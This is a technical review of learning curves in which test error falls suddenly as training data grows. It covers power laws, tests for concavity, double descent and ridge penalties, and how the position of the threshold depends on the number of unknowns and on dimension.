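# Cliff-shaped learning curves: sudden falls in test error as training data grows, and the effect of dimension

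## Learning curves, power laws and what counts as a cliff

In machine learning, a learning curve shows how a trained model's error changes with the number of training examples. For most models the error falls slowly and regularly, and each doubling of the data reduces it by less than the one before. On some tasks the curve has a cliff, where the error collapses within a narrow range of training-set sizes after hardly changing over a wide range or falling at an ordinary pace.

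The simplest cliff comes from a linear rule. Suppose a hidden rule multiplies each of 100 input numbers by its own fixed weight and adds the results, with no noise. A learner sees the inputs and outputs and must find the 100 weights. After 99 examples, infinitely many sets of weights still fit the data. The 100th example leaves only the true set, because 100 independent equations determine 100 unknowns, and every later prediction is exact.

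Before the 100th example, the error depends on how the learner chooses among the weights that fit the data. The usual choice is the smallest such weights. If the inputs point evenly in all directions, the average squared error is then 90% of its starting value after 10 examples, 50% after 50, 10% after 90, 1% after 99 and zero after 100. This is a straight line on ordinary axes, and it looks like a cliff only when the errors are compared as ratios. Going from 10 examples to 20 cuts the error by about a ninth, while going from 50 to 99, also roughly a doubling, cuts it by a factor of 50.

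Other tasks show no such slope before the drop. In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) built a two-class problem with 100 inputs, of which 99 are pure noise and the last is the correct label scaled down to a hundredth of its size. With fewer than 100 examples, a linear classifier can fit the labels using the noise alone, and it does so because the useful input is so small. Its test error stays near one half, the level of random guessing, and then drops to zero at 100 examples. The flat stretch before the drop is called a plateau.

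### Test error, dimension and the power law

Error here means test error, a trained model's error on fresh examples from the same source as its training data. The training-set size, n, is the number of examples the model learned from. To draw a learning curve, an experimenter trains a new model from scratch at each of several values of n and plots test error against n. Test error also depends on which examples happen to be drawn, so Viering and Loog define the curve as an average over many training sets of the same size.

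Dimension, d, means the number of input coordinates, or the number of unknown weights where the two are equal, as they are in both tasks above. Often what matters is the number of examples per dimension, n/d. (Physicists tend to write that ratio as α, a letter that in what follows stands for something else, the exponent of a power law.)

A power law is the standard description of a curve without a cliff. It has the form

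test error = A·n^(−α) + E

where A sets the height, the exponent α sets how fast the error falls, and E is the irreducible error, the part that remains however much data anyone adds. Mislabelled test examples are one source of it. On a log-log plot, where both axes are logarithmic, a power law with E = 0 is a straight line with slope −α. If E is above zero, the line bends and flattens out towards E.

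In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured such curves by training networks on increasingly large subsets of large datasets, using roughly 50 years of processor time. They found power laws in all four domains they tested (translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition), with exponents mostly between 0.07 and 0.35. Halving the reducible part of the error takes about seven times as much data at an exponent of 0.35 and about 20,000 times as much at 0.07. Better architectures lowered the whole curve but did not change its exponent.

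Hestness and colleagues also divided a typical learning curve into three regions. With little data, the model does no better than guessing. Error then falls as a power law, and finally levels off at the irreducible error. Viering and Loog point out that the 2017 study tested no rival formula and did not analyse how well the power law fitted, and they regard it as only a good candidate for the middle region. For some learners, such as decision trees, exponential curves have fitted better in some studies.

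### Two meanings of a sudden fall

Wang, Zablotchi and colleagues coined the term "cliff-learning" in *Cliff-Learning* (2023) for stretches of a learning curve where error falls faster than a power law. They observed this while adapting large pre-trained image models to new tasks with little data. On a log-log plot, such a stretch is concave, meaning the curve gets steeper as n grows. A power law is either straight or flattening on this plot, so a concave stretch is evidence that no single power law describes the curve there.

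Their explanation is based on the learner's prior, meaning what a method assumes or favours before it has any data. Least squares assumes a linear rule, and when the rule really is linear it reaches zero error at n = d. A nearest-neighbour method, which copies the answer of the most similar training example, does not assume a linear rule. On the same noiseless task, its error follows a power law with exponent 2/d. With 100 inputs that exponent is 0.02, and halving the error would take about a million billion times as much data. The cliff therefore depends on both the task and the method. Noise makes it less sharp. When Wang and colleagues added noise to a rule with 100 weights, and penalised large weights to keep the fit stable, they got what they call a soft cliff around 100 examples.

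But concavity is a fairly weak test for a cliff. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, shows that if a learner meets K equally common situations and masters each one the first time it appears, the unmastered share after n examples is about e^(−n/K). This exponential eventually falls below every power law, and it curves downwards on a log-log plot. Yet on ordinary axes it has no plateau or sudden drop, and it falls fastest at the start. The three-region curve of Hestness and colleagues also has a concave bend, at the shoulder between the guessing region and the power-law region. If every such shoulder counted as a cliff, nearly all learning curves would have one, so the steepness of the fall and the range of n it covers matter at least as much as the direction of the bend.

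Physicists had an older, stricter idea of a sudden fall. Around 1990, researchers applying statistical mechanics to learning borrowed the term "phase transition", which in physics covers abrupt changes such as freezing. They most often studied the perceptron, a unit that adds up weighted inputs and answers yes or no according to the sign of the total. According to *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990), test error eventually falls in proportion to 1/n, a power law, if training minimises a smooth error over continuously varying weights, but it can drop discontinuously to zero if the weights can take only discrete values. *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* later proved this drop rigorously for weights of +1 or −1. With about 2.08 random examples per weight, the chance that any wrong perceptron still fits the data approaches zero as the number of weights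 grows.

The learning curve can have a discontinuity only in what physicists call the thermodynamic limit, which Haussler, Kearns and colleagues explain in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*. If the number of weights grows while n stays fixed, the learner has too few examples to learn the rule. So theorists let both grow without bound at a fixed ratio, and ask what the error is at different ratios, such as half as many examples as weights or twice as many. With any finite number of weights, some training sets determine the rule a little earlier than others, so the average error falls steeply instead of jumping. Viering and Loog accordingly warn that transitions that are sharp in theory will be more gradual in practice.

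Here, a "cliff" is a fall in error faster than any power law, and a "jump" is a true discontinuity in the infinite limit. The linear rule from the opening has a cliff but no jump. Plotted against n/d, its average error is the same straight line in every dimension and reaches zero at n/d = 1 without a break. Viering and Loog's noisy classification task comes much closer to a jump, with error falling from about one half to zero after a single additional example.

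### Data, training time and model size

Reports of sudden learning often use different horizontal axes. Novikov distinguishes between the amount of data, the number of training steps, and overall resources, including model size and computing power. He adds that a claim about a curve's shape is meaningful only if its author names the axis. In this report, the axis is the amount of data.

Training time is easily confused with the amount of training data, because many researchers also use "learning curve" for the error of one model during one training run. Viering and Loog call that a training curve. Training curves can also fall suddenly, most famously in grokking, where a model fits its training data early but succeeds on new examples only much later. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on half of all possible division problems in arithmetic modulo 97.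 The network got nearly all of the training half right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely rose before 100,000 steps and came close to 100% only near a million. The training set stayed the same throughout the run, so the result doesn't show how error changes with the amount of data.

Training-set size and training time interact. In another task, combining permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that near 25–30% of the full table, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Most experiments stop after a set number of steps (100,000 for most of theirs), so a training set that looks too small may only have needed a longer run. A threshold measured with a fixed number of steps can therefore be higher than the one longer training would show. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) distinguishes the critical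 data size, at which generalisation first becomes possible, from the time a model then takes to generalise. In the simple model of *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), the number of examples per dimension helps determine both whether grokking happens and when, together with the starting weights, the strength of the signal and the penalty on large weights.

Grokking may not extend far beyond toy problems. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it shows up mostly on small algorithmic datasets, weakens as the dataset grows, and had not appeared in its standard form in realistic settings. These observations concern changes over training time, so they leave open how common cliffs are as the amount of training data grows.

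The remaining axis is model size and computing power, and most of the reported capability jumps in language models occur along it. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) plotted performance against training compute and number of parameters. They left out dataset size because many model families used the same number of training examples for every model size, so a jump on one of their plots is not evidence of a cliff in n. Model size is also different from dimension, since a network with millions of parameters can be trained on a task with only 100 inputs.

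*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) fits a single formula in which the number of parameters, dataset size and number of training steps all vary at once.

### What a forecaster misses

With the linear rule, a forecaster who had data only up to 50 examples would see the error fall to 75% of its starting value at 25 examples and 50% at 50. A power law through those two points has an exponent of about 0.58, so learning would seem to be going well, with the error falling faster than Hestness and colleagues usually saw. Extrapolating that power law predicts an error of 33% after 100 examples, when the true error is zero. It also predicts that reaching 1% will take about 40,000 examples, when it takes 99. A forecaster would do even worse on Viering and Loog's classification task. After 90 examples the error rate would look like coin-flipping, and the forecaster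 would naturally conclude that the inputs contain nothing to learn, but ten more examples would show that conclusion to be wrong.

Mistakes like these cost money when someone is deciding how much data to collect or whether to give up on a task. They also bear on AI safety, since a developer who expects steady progress may be unprepared for an ability that appears suddenly. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, give that as one reason for wanting better formulas. Their formula joins several power-law segments with smooth bends, and it extrapolated best on 69% of the image-classification tasks they tried and 75% of the language tasks. No rival formula was best on more than 14% of either. But the location and sharpness of each bend have to be estimated from data, and a sharp bend has almost no effect on the points before it.

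Anyone with a measured curve therefore needs to find out whether it shows a cliff, or only a power law with some scatter or the effect of a badly tuned model. (Hestness and colleagues saw poorly tuned networks stuck at guessing level on datasets that were large enough to learn from.) If there is a cliff, they also need to know at what training-set size the error falls, how that size changes with dimension, and whether the fall takes a few percent more data or a tenfold increase. A final question is whether somebody who had seen only the early part of the curve could have predicted the fall.

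## Measuring a learning curve and testing it for a cliff

Testing a learning curve for a cliff requires choosing which training-set sizes, n, to measure. Even spacing on a logarithmic scale works well because a power law and a cliff differ in how the error responds to a given percentage of extra data. Doubling n each time covers a wide range with few measurements, since ten doublings lead from 10,000 examples to about 10 million. But a grid of doublings can't distinguish a fall that takes 5% more data from one that takes 90% more. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025), a large public database of learning curves, increases n by about 9% at each step, compared with about 41% in the database's first version. Starting with doublings and then adding sizes wherever the error drops quickly takes fewer measurements than using small steps throughout.

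Each size also needs several training sets. A result depends partly on which examples the learner gets and partly on the seed, the random number that fixes its starting weights and the order of its data. Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, model the variance of the measured error as a constant plus a term proportional to 1/n. The constant comes from the seed and the 1/n term from the choice of examples. With little data, the choice of examples can dominate, so changing only the seed would miss most of the scatter. The scatter should also peak around a cliff, because only some training sets of that size determine the rule. It helps if each run adds examples to its previous training set instead of drawing a new one, so that every run has its own learning curve.

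The learner then needs retuning at every size because, as Viering and Loog point out, the best settings can depend strongly on n. Regularization, the penalty on complicated solutions, needs particular care. Too little of it can make a linear learner's error rise near n = d before falling again (double descent), and can also hide a cliff. When Wang and colleagues trained networks on smooth wave patterns, they got a soft cliff if they penalized high frequencies and a power law if they didn't. Tuning also uses data. In some of their image experiments, they used 10,000 validation images to decide when to stop training and left them out of n, though they conceded that strictly these images should be counted. A threshold of a few hundred examples means less if the learner needed thousands more for tuning.

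For each training set size, the experimenter should report the median error and the spread over runs. Wang and colleagues plotted the median and full range of 50 trials. If all the runs have curves of the same shape but the error falls earlier in some than in others, the median is the curve of the middle run and keeps its steepness, while the mean may not resemble any run's curve.

The number of test examples needed depends on the size of the differences sought. With m test examples and an error rate e, the standard error is √(e(1−e)/m). On a plateau at 50% error, 10,000 test examples give a standard error of half a percentage point, so a decline of one point along the plateau would barely stand out. At 1% error, the same test set gives a standard error of a tenth of a point, which is good enough. At 0.01%, the learner makes only about one mistake on the whole test set. *Learning Curve Theory*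 (Hutter, 2021) finds a similar requirement for repeated runs of a simple memorising learner, where the number of runs averaged must be large compared with one over the error. The bottom of a cliff is therefore the hardest part to measure. Even a perfect score on 10,000 examples is compatible with a true error of 0.03%.

### The concavity test

Write x for log n. A power law becomes A·e^(−αx) + E, and its height on a log-log plot is

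L(x) = log(A·e^(−αx) + E)

Wang and colleagues prove that this curve never bends downwards. Let u = A·e^(−αx), the reducible part of the error. Differentiating twice gives

L′(x) = −α·u/(u + E)

L″(x) = α²·u·E/(u + E)²

Nothing in the second derivative can be negative, so the slope never gets steeper as n grows.

On a concave stretch, a learning curve lies below the tangent drawn at any point. Any power law with the same height and slope at that point lies on or above the tangent. To the right of the point, the learning curve therefore falls faster than the power law, whatever the values of A, α and E.

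With measured data the test needs only three sizes in equal ratio, such as 20, 40 and 80. On a power law, the square of the middle error never exceeds the product of the outer two. For the noiseless linear rule with 100 weights, the errors at these sizes are 80%, 60% and 20% of the starting value. The square of the middle one is 0.36 and the product of the others is 0.16, so no power law passes through all three. (Real measurements scatter, so the gap has to be large compared with the spread between runs.)

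This test is easy to pass, since even the ordinary bend between guessing and a power law is concave on log-log axes. For example, an error of (1 + n/1000)^(−1/2) is flat at first and then turns into an ordinary power law. It is concave at every n, but it is not a cliff in the everyday sense, because its slope never gets steeper than one half and going from 90% to 10% of its starting error takes 422 times as much data.

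### Local exponent and width

Two more numbers, the local exponent and the width, distinguish a gentle shoulder like this one from a steep fall. The local exponent is the downward slope of the log-log plot at one point. It is log(e₁/e₂)/log(n₂/n₁) between neighbouring training-set sizes n₁ and n₂ with errors e₁ and e₂. The width is the factor by which n must grow for the reducible error to fall from 90% to 10% of its plateau value. The table gives both numbers for five simple curves that start from an error of 1 and have no irreducible error.

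| Curve | Local exponent at 90% | Local exponent at 10% | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, n^(−1/2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 81 |
| Power law, n^(−1) | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Shoulder, (1 + n/1000)^(−1/2) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 422 |
| Exponential, e^(−n/K) | 0.1 | 2.3 | 22 |
| Linear rule, 1 − n/d | 0.1 | 9 | 9 |

The exponential is much narrower than the n^(−1/2) power law, which fits the intuition that exponentials fall fast. But the n^(−1) power law is narrower still, although it is perfectly straight on a log-log plot and has no cliff. Width measures how much extra data the fall takes, and the n^(−1) power law has exactly the same width as the linear rule. The local exponent, which shows whether the fall is speeding up, distinguishes the two. It stays at 1 for the power law but climbs to 9 for the linear rule, then to 99 with one example to go.

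A power law with exponent α has a width of 9^(1/α). Hestness and colleagues mostly found exponents of 0.35 or less, which give widths above 500. A measured width of ten or twenty on a real task would therefore be unusual, whatever the curvature.

The local exponent and the width of the fall both depend on the irreducible error. Ignoring this error makes the local exponent too small, since the slope on a power law is α times the reducible share of the error. The width can't be measured if the curve stops halfway down, because its floor is still unknown. The usual remedy is to fit a power law with an offset to the points after the fall. Viering and Loog recommend keeping some training-set sizes out of the fit to check it.

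To establish a jump, an experimenter would also need curves at several dimensions, to see whether the width shrinks towards 1.

### False alarms and hidden cliffs

A strict metric can produce a plateau even when learning is steady. Suppose a task asks for ten-digit answers, the error on each digit falls as n^(−1/2), and the digits go wrong independently. If only fully correct answers count, the error is 94% at 16 examples, 65% at 100 and 10% at 10,000. This curve has a flat start and a concave bend, neither of which exists in the error per digit. Scoring the digits separately shows whether they were improving all along. The width of the fall also shows that this curve is not a cliff, since it is 385 for whole answers and only 81 for single digits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly warns that a sudden change during training may be a property of the benchmark if only test accuracy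 changes.

The choice of axes can also mislead. An error of e^(−n/1000) is 99% at 10 examples, 90% at 100, 37% at 1,000 and practically zero at 10,000. With n on a logarithmic axis, this looks like a plateau followed by a collapse, but on linear axes it shows neither. The width is 22 on either plot, which is a good reason to report it with any figure.

Coarse spacing between training-set sizes can hide the difference between a cliff and a steady power law. If the error is measured only at 1,000 examples, where it is 50%, and at 10,000, where it is 5%, the average local exponent is 1 whether the error followed a steady power law or dropped sharply at 3,000. Telling them apart requires measurements at more sizes. Dense spacing, however, can reveal drops in error that are unrelated to the task. Yan and colleagues found error peaks for a standard neural network at the same few training-set sizes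 on different datasets. The software processes examples in batches, and at those sizes the last batch held only one or a few examples, which disrupted training. The recovery from such a peak looks like sudden learning, but it depends on the batch size.

The most familiar false alarm is a single lucky run, which can be detected by repeating the measurement with different training data. Changing only the random seed isn't enough. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) trained XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, to predict delivery times. Its error was 0.5529 at 20,000 examples, 0.5528 at 40,000 and 0.5503 at 80,000, with a standard deviation of only 0.0001 over ten seeds. The bend at 40,000 is far larger than the variation between seeds, but all ten seeds used the same training examples at each size, so their spread doesn't show how much the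 error would change with a different 80,000 examples. Even if the bend is real, it isn't a cliff, because the local exponent of the steeper step is only about 0.007.

Conversely, averaging runs can hide cliffs that every run has. If many runs each drop from 50% error to zero at a single size, and those sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 100 and 1,000, the mean falls gradually. Its width is 6.3, compared with about 1 for each run. Averaging can also create a false plateau, as Novikov notes. If half the runs drop at 100 examples and half at 10,000, the mean error is 25% between those sizes, although no run ever has that error.

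Psychologists have long known that averaging can hide sudden learning. People learning to sort objects by a rule may discover it suddenly but at different times, and *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* explains that a group average then mixes those who have the rule with those who lack it. The psychologist William Estes warned in the 1950s that infinitely many sets of individual curves could produce the same mean curve. *Slow or sudden* describes the same problem in animal experiments, where averaging obscures how rapidly many animals go from naive to expert. In machine learning, the problem is easy to avoid by plotting each run separately or by aligning the runs at the point where each one falls before averaging them. The same precaution is needed for language models trained from different seeds.

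### How common cliffs are on real data

Yan and colleagues ran the largest systematic search for oddly shaped learning curves. Their database covers 32 learning methods on 265 datasets of tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet), and their main analysis uses a curated subset of 72 datasets. Training sets start at 16 examples, and each curve averages 25 repeats with different splits of the data. Nearly all the methods ran with default settings.

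A curve counts as ill-behaved if the error rises significantly between any two training-set sizes, or if the curve is significantly non-convex. To test convexity, Yan and colleagues search every triple of sizes for the one where the middle error lies furthest above the straight line between the outer two. They then run a paired t-test over the 25 repeats, dividing the usual 5% significance level by the number of triples to correct for the search. A curve with 50 sizes has 19,600 triples, so a violation counts only if its p-value is below about three in a million. A slightly more lenient correction raises the share of ill-behaved curves from about 15% to 19%.

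Without rescaling of the inputs, the exact figure is 14.9% on the curated datasets and 15.4% on the full collection. Both figures include curves where the error gets worse with more data, so neither measures how often cliffs occur. Of the curated curves, 5.0% have a peak and 6.1% end higher than they were earlier. The 11.5% that fail the convexity test aren't a count of cliffs either, because that test compares the curve with a straight line on ordinary axes. An exponential fall is convex on those axes, although it is concave on a log-log plot. The test therefore misses mild cliffs, and it also flags peaks.

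Yan and colleagues give no number for what they call phase transitions, meaning abrupt improvements. They considered such shapes somewhat subjective and fairly rare, built no detector, and picked out examples by hand. The examples come mainly from the standard neural network, whose abrupt falls consistently disappeared once the inputs were rescaled, and from TabNet, a neural network designed for large tables. TabNet had non-convex curves on 72% of the 72 curated datasets, while gradient-boosted trees had no ill-behaved curves on the same datasets. Judging from the published figures for each method, TabNet alone accounts for roughly a quarter of all the non-convex curves. Most of TabNet's departures from convexity seem to be abrupt falls at small training-set sizes, sometimes several in one curve. Yan and colleagues suspect that its default settings don't suit small datasets, but it is not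 known whether proper tuning would remove the falls.

Rubachev and colleagues did tune, giving most methods 100 trials at every training size. They took eight large tabular tasks, including flight delays, bank fraud and weather, and kept the test sets fixed. They repeatedly doubled the training set from 10,000 examples, where the small datasets stop, up to around ten million. Power laws with an offset fitted the resulting 71 curves well, accounting on average for between 93% and 99% of the variation in error, depending on the task. On seven of the eight tasks, forcing all methods to share one exponent made almost no difference to the fit.

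They were not looking for cliffs, and a curve could fit their points well but still miss a small bend like the one in the delivery data, since each curve had at most eleven points and the training data doubled between them. Their main test sets also come from later dates than the training data, or from different search queries, so the curves reflect both learning and adaptation to change. Still, the total fall in error was small, which leaves little room for a collapse. On the task of predicting cooking times, 900 times as much data lowered XGBoost's error by 2.5%.

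The two studies are compatible if cliffs on tabular data occur mostly below 10,000 examples, or mostly in badly tuned models. Comparing them can't show which, because they differ in both respects. The range of n clearly can matter, though. In Wang and colleagues' image experiments, the cliffs came early and the curves returned to power laws as the data grew. Wang and colleagues suggest that an earlier study of transfer learning found only power laws because even its smallest training sets were too large.

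## Finding the threshold by counting unknowns

If we know the form of the rule behind the data, we can sometimes work out where a cliff will come before training any models. We count the unknown numbers in the rule, since each noiseless example supplies one equation. A linear rule with 100 weights has 100 unknowns, and the error reaches zero at 100 examples. But the count is little help in predicting how the error changes before that point, and noise or a wrong assumption about the rule's form can make the error peak there instead of falling.

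### Why the linear rule needs exactly d examples

The d true weights form a vector v, and ‖v‖² is the sum of their squares. Suppose the d inputs are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. If the learned weights differ from v by a vector e, then the test error, which is the average squared error on fresh examples, equals ‖e‖², the squared distance between the learned and true weights.

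One noiseless example reveals the component of v in the direction of that example's inputs. After n examples, the learner knows the part of v that lies in the n-dimensional space spanned by the examples, and nothing about the rest. The minimum-norm fit, which has the smallest weights among all exact fits, gets the known part right and sets the rest to zero, since anything else would make the weights larger without improving the fit. The examples point in random directions, so their span captures, on average, a share n/d of the squared length of v. What remains is the error:

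average error = ‖v‖²(1 − n/d), for n up to d

Nakkiran (2019) points out in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* that gradient descent starting from zero weights ends at this same fit, so the formula also covers a linear model trained the way neural networks are.

With 100 inputs and 50 examples, individual runs scatter around the average by about 7% of the starting error. At 100 examples the scatter disappears, because 100 random directions are linearly independent with probability 1, so every training set determines the rule. Krogh and Hertz (1992), in *Generalization in a linear perceptron in the presence of noise*, call this point, n/d = 1, a phase transition from imperfect to perfect generalisation. However, the error falls to zero in a straight line with a width of 9, so the cliff appears only on a log-log plot. The local exponent there is n/(d − n), which is 1 at n = d/2, 9 at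 n = 0.9d, and grows without limit as n approaches d.

### The same count with a plateau

Viering and Loog's classification task also has 100 unknown weights, one for each of 99 noise inputs and one for a tiny useful input, but its error rate stays at one half until the 100th training example, when it falls to zero. They used the pseudo-Fisher classifier, which finds the minimum-norm fit to labels of +1 and −1 and classifies by the sign of the output.

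The plateau occurs because the correct solution needs a large weight. The useful input is y/100, where y is the label, so reproducing y from it takes a weight of 100, which adds 10,000 to the sum of squared weights. The noise inputs can reproduce the n training labels with a much smaller sum of squares, n/(98 − n) on average, which is about 1 at 50 examples, 11 at 90 and 97 at 97. The minimum-norm fit therefore relies almost entirely on the noise inputs. After 90 examples, the useful input moves the output on a fresh example by about 0.001 in the right direction, while the noise inputs move it by about 3 in a random direction, so the error rate is 49.99%.

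With 99 examples, the noise inputs alone can still fit every label, typically with squared weights that sum to around 200. With 100 examples, there are 100 equations but only 99 noise weights, so the noise inputs alone can no longer fit every label. The only exact fit then has a weight of 100 on the useful input and zero on the others, and it classifies every new example correctly.

Now suppose the useful input were y itself instead of y/100. A weight of 1 would be enough, and the same calculation gives an error rate of about 31% at 20 examples, 15% at 50 and 2% at 80. The plateau is gone, although the number of unknowns and the information in the inputs are exactly the same. So before concluding that a flat curve reflects something deep about a task, it is worth rescaling the inputs and measuring again. (The abrupt falls that Yan and colleagues saw in a standard neural network disappeared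 after rescaling, possibly for a similar reason.)

### Noise produces a peak at the threshold

Real outputs usually contain noise, so suppose each training output of the linear rule has random noise with standard deviation σ. When n is at most d, the minimum-norm fit still passes through every training output, so its weights fit all of the noise too.

The damage this does depends on how much each example differs from the others. Each example's inputs have a part that the other n − 1 examples span and a remainder that lies in the other d − n + 1 dimensions. Only weights along this remainder can fit the noise specific to that example, and they have to be large if the remainder is short. The expected damage is σ² divided by the squared length of the remainder. With d = 100, this squared length averages 51 at 50 examples but only 3 at 98.

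Averaging the reciprocal of the squared length gives 1/(d − n − 1), and there are n such contributions. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, prove the resulting formulas, which are exact for any finite n and d in the ranges given:

average error = ‖v‖²(1 − n/d) + σ²n/(d − n − 1), for n ≤ d − 2

average error = σ²d/(n − d − 1), for n ≥ d + 2

Both leave out the irreducible error, σ². Beyond the threshold the first term is gone, and more data only averages out the noise.

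The table gives the average error for d = 100, ‖v‖ = 1 and σ = 0.1, so the noise variance is 1% of the signal variance. The last column gives the error when a penalty on large weights is added, as explained below.

| Examples | No noise | Noise, no penalty | Noise, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 98 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 110 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
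| 200 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The noise hardly matters at 50 examples, but by 98 it has pushed the error back up to 1.0, the same as for a model with no training data. Without a penalty, the error reaches a low of about 0.2 around 89 examples and doesn't fall below that level again until 107. Adding 15 examples to a training set of 89 would therefore make the model worse.

At 99, 100 and 101 examples the average error is infinite. Every run has a finite error, but a few training sets contain an example that is almost entirely a combination of the others, and these sets produce errors so large that the average does not converge as more runs are added. A mean measured at these sizes depends mainly on the worst run, so the median is the sensible statistic to plot.

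This peak is called double descent because the error falls, rises and then falls again. The name dates from 2019 and originally described plots of error against model size, where a peak appears as the number of weights passes the number of examples. The peak in learning curves was known earlier. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) reports that Vallet and co-workers demonstrated it in experiments in 1989 and that Opper and co-workers gave a first theory in 1990. It also notes that some methods show no peak, such as the support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes.

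Double descent can be mistaken for a cliff because the error falls steeply after its peak. Between 98 and 200 examples, the error drops a hundredfold while the amount of data only doubles. But the first part of that drop, from 1.0 to 0.2, only reverses an earlier rise that the method itself caused, since the error was already 0.2 at 89 examples. A curve that starts at 98 examples would not show that earlier rise.

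The peak can also be hard to see in practice. An earlier paper by Krogh and Hertz found that training slows down drastically as n approaches the threshold from either side. Gradient descent is slowest to learn the directions that the examples barely cover, which are also where noise causes the most error. A run that stops after a fixed number of steps may therefore never reach the high-error solution, and its measured peak will then be lower than the formula predicts.

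### A penalty turns the peak into a soft cliff

Ridge regression minimises the squared error on the training examples plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. The fit no longer has to pass through every noisy output, so it can avoid the very large weights needed to do so. Neural-network researchers call this penalty weight decay. Krogh and Hertz (1991) showed in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* that a penalty of the right size reduces the effect of noise.

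The right size turns out to be simple. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, prove that for this linear problem the best penalty is

λ = dσ²/‖v‖²

at every training-set size. This is the variance of the noise divided by the average squared weight, and in the example it equals 1. They also prove that with this penalty, or any larger one, an extra example never raises the average error. Too large a penalty costs some accuracy but doesn't bring the peak back. Nobody knows σ and ‖v‖ in advance, of course, but Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, show that choosing λ by cross-validation (testing each candidate on held-out training examples) does equally well in the limit of large n and d.

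For large d, random matrix theory gives the error with the best penalty as σ²t, where t is the positive solution of

λt² + (n − d + λ)t = d

This equation gives the last column of the table. The peak has vanished, leaving the soft cliff that Wang and colleagues found with the same values of d, σ and λ. The error falls to 10% of its starting value at 99 examples, so counting unknowns still gives nearly the right threshold. The width is 9.8, barely more than in the noiseless case. The local exponent is 0.9 at 50 examples and 4.1 at 90. It peaks at about 5 near 103 examples, then falls back towards 1, the exponent of an ordinary 1/n power law.

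The soft cliff is steeper when there is less noise. When the noise is small, the highest local exponent is roughly ‖v‖/(2σ), which gives 5 for σ = 0.1 and 50 for σ = 0.01. For σ = 0.5 the equation gives a maximum of only 1.25, so although a linear task with this much noise has a threshold in theory, its measured learning curve would be very hard to tell from a power law.

These results assume inputs of equal variance and noise of the same strength everywhere. Nakkiran and his co-authors construct a case with uneven noise in which test error rises with more data even under the best-tuned ridge penalty. According to the review of earlier work in *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026), other input distributions can produce several peaks, and the best penalty can be zero or negative. Still, *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) reports that a small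 ridge penalty removed the peak on both synthetic and real data. If a steep fall in test error disappears under a modest penalty, it was probably the descent from a peak.

### When the unknowns outnumber the inputs

The linear rule has as many unknowns as inputs. Wang and colleagues also studied a task where the two numbers differ. The input is a point in a square, given by two coordinates, and the output is a band-limited function, meaning a sum of waves that complete at most B cycles across the square along each axis. For B = 2, each wave has an integer frequency from −2 to 2 along each axis, which makes 5 × 5 = 25 combinations. Reversing both signs gives the same wave, so there are 13 distinct cosines (one of them a constant) and 12 distinct sines. Their heights are the unknowns, so there are (2B + 1)² = 25 unknowns.

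In principle, then, 25 noiseless samples at points drawn at random from the square determine the whole function with probability 1. Wang and colleagues say that any 25 distinct points will do, but that isn't quite right. If all 25 lie on one horizontal line, they determine only how the function varies along that line, which involves five unknowns. Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026) give an even smaller example in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, with two waves that can't be told apart from two samples because they take the same values at both points.

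Wang and colleagues then trained a neural network with three hidden layers on random samples of such a function. An ordinary network isn't restricted to 25 waves. Its error followed a power law and eventually levelled off at a value that depended on the size of the network, with no cliff at 25 examples. In another set of runs, they added a penalty on high frequencies. At each training step, they evaluated the network at 20,000 random points, found the combination of the 25 permitted waves that came closest to its outputs, and penalised the difference. The penalty uses only the network's own outputs, so it needs no extra labelled data. With it, the learning curve had a soft cliff around 25 examples.

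The comparison is good because the network and the task are the same in both cases. One weakness is that Wang and colleagues used 512 additional labelled points, about 20 times the 25 the theory requires, both to decide when to stop training and to measure the test error. But these points affected training only through the stopping time, and reusing them can't easily explain why only one of the curves has a cliff.

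After the cliff, the penalised network's error rises slightly in places instead of falling steadily, and Wang and colleagues leave the reason open. One possible explanation is a mild form of double descent. The data contain no noise, but the penalty only discourages high frequencies, so some may remain in the network and disturb the fit. However, a double-descent peak should occur at the threshold, and these rises come after it.

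With d input coordinates, the number of unknowns becomes (2B + 1)^d. For B = 2, that is 125 in three dimensions, 3,125 in five and nearly 10 million in ten, whereas a linear rule needs three, five and ten examples. So a forecaster who knows the number of inputs but not the form of the rule knows very little about where the threshold is.

### Does a cliff require a matching prior?

Wang and colleagues conclude from these models that the better a method's prior matches the task, the more cliff-learning occurs. The band-limited experiment supports this, since building in the right frequencies produced a cliff. So does the noiseless linear rule, where least squares has a cliff and a nearest-neighbour method doesn't.

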